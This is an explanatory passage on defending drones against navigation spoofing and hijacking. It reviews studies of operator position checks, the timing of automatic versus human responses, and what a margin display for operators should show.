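Some places are easier to recognise than others. *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) analyses 641 checks from the Duke experiment. Participants compared road patterns in 59% of the checks and were wrong in 15% of those. They were wrong in about 20% of the checks that relied on terrain and 19% of those that used landmarks. It therefore makes sense to plan a route past distinctive roads and to ask for a check there.

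Elfar and colleagues wrote software that chooses a drone's route and the time of each check. It treats the flight as a game on a grid, in which an attacker can deflect each move by up to 45 degrees. A drone flying north could be one square off course after one move and six squares off after six. Since the drone cannot observe the attacker's choices, the software plans a series of moves and a check, then works out everywhere the attacker could have taken the drone.

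For each of those places, a model predicts how likely the operator is to judge correctly whether the camera view matches the map. The model learned from people's ratings of how similar pairs of images looked. The software then selects the plan with the highest guaranteed chance of avoiding hazards and ending in a successful check.

In the 2019 case study, a longer wait before the check lowered the guaranteed chance of a correct answer, because the drone could by then be in more places, some of which looked like the place on the map. The software could not guarantee any chance of reaching the target against the worst attack unless the mission included more than four checks.

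The calculation is too slow to repeat in flight. Looking eight moves ahead took about 92 minutes, compared with less than three seconds for three moves. The calculation also assumes that a second check is as likely to succeed as the first, but an operator who has mistaken one crossroads for another may well make the same mistake again.

Elfar and colleagues then showed people images of places where an attacker could have taken the drone and asked which looked less like the target. Participants with enough time tended to choose places from the route that the software considered safer. A group with little time showed no clear preference, and its members said they mostly picked the upper image because they could not inspect the lower one. Operators who are asked for a check therefore need enough time to look properly.

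### Human judgement or automatic response?

An operator can also use context that the drone lacks, and may know that a nearby military exercise is jamming satellite signals or that the emergency landing site is full of children. But the operator needs a working link, and an attacker who jams it cuts off both the camera view and the operator's commands. The operator also has to trust the drone to the right degree. *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* studied 32 air-force officers supervising a ground vehicle and found that greater suspicion went with worse team performance. This could be because suspicion distracts people, or because people become suspicious when a mission is going badly.

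The time left is a good basis for deciding whether the system or its operator should act. The drone in the worked budget has 1.5 seconds to deal with a hijacked motor, so the response must be automatic. A slow loss of position accuracy can leave time for a human check. Suppose a drone has 60 seconds of escape time left and its landing site is 30 seconds away. It can carry on for up to 30 seconds while the operator checks the problem, as long as it gets no farther from the site. If no answer arrives by then, for example because the link is lost, the drone diverts to the site.

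An answer of "no attack" should not automatically restart the escape time, because the participants at Duke gave that answer in 22% of real attacks. It would be safer to restart it only when the operator has identified a landmark that fixes the drone's actual position. The new escape time should allow for the error in that position fix.

### What a margin display should show

An operator deciding whether to override a diversion needs more than a warning light or a score. A useful display might include the following.

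| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Time left to decide | 30 seconds until the drone must divert |
| Where the drone could be | A shaded area on the map, with the border marked |
| Age of the evidence | Last trustworthy position fix 40 seconds ago |
| What has shrunk | Braking at half strength |
| What happens next | Diverts to the northern landing site if nobody answers |

The shaded area matters because a single dot would make the false position look certain. The display could also show the two time estimates that Azzam and colleagues compared for a chemical plant, one that assumes the current readings are correct and one that allows for hidden errors.

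These experiments give only indirect evidence about whether showing operators the margin would help. The screen at Duke showed the map, the camera view, arrival times, damage and messages, but not the margin. The image test supports giving people a realistic amount of time, though it did not test a countdown. Taylor (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, studied student pilots in a simulator that falsified the navigation data but left the view outside unchanged. A similar set-up could test a margin display by giving it to half the pilots. Some of the attacks should also falsify the displayed margin, because a pilot who sees a reassuring number could ignore the view through the window.
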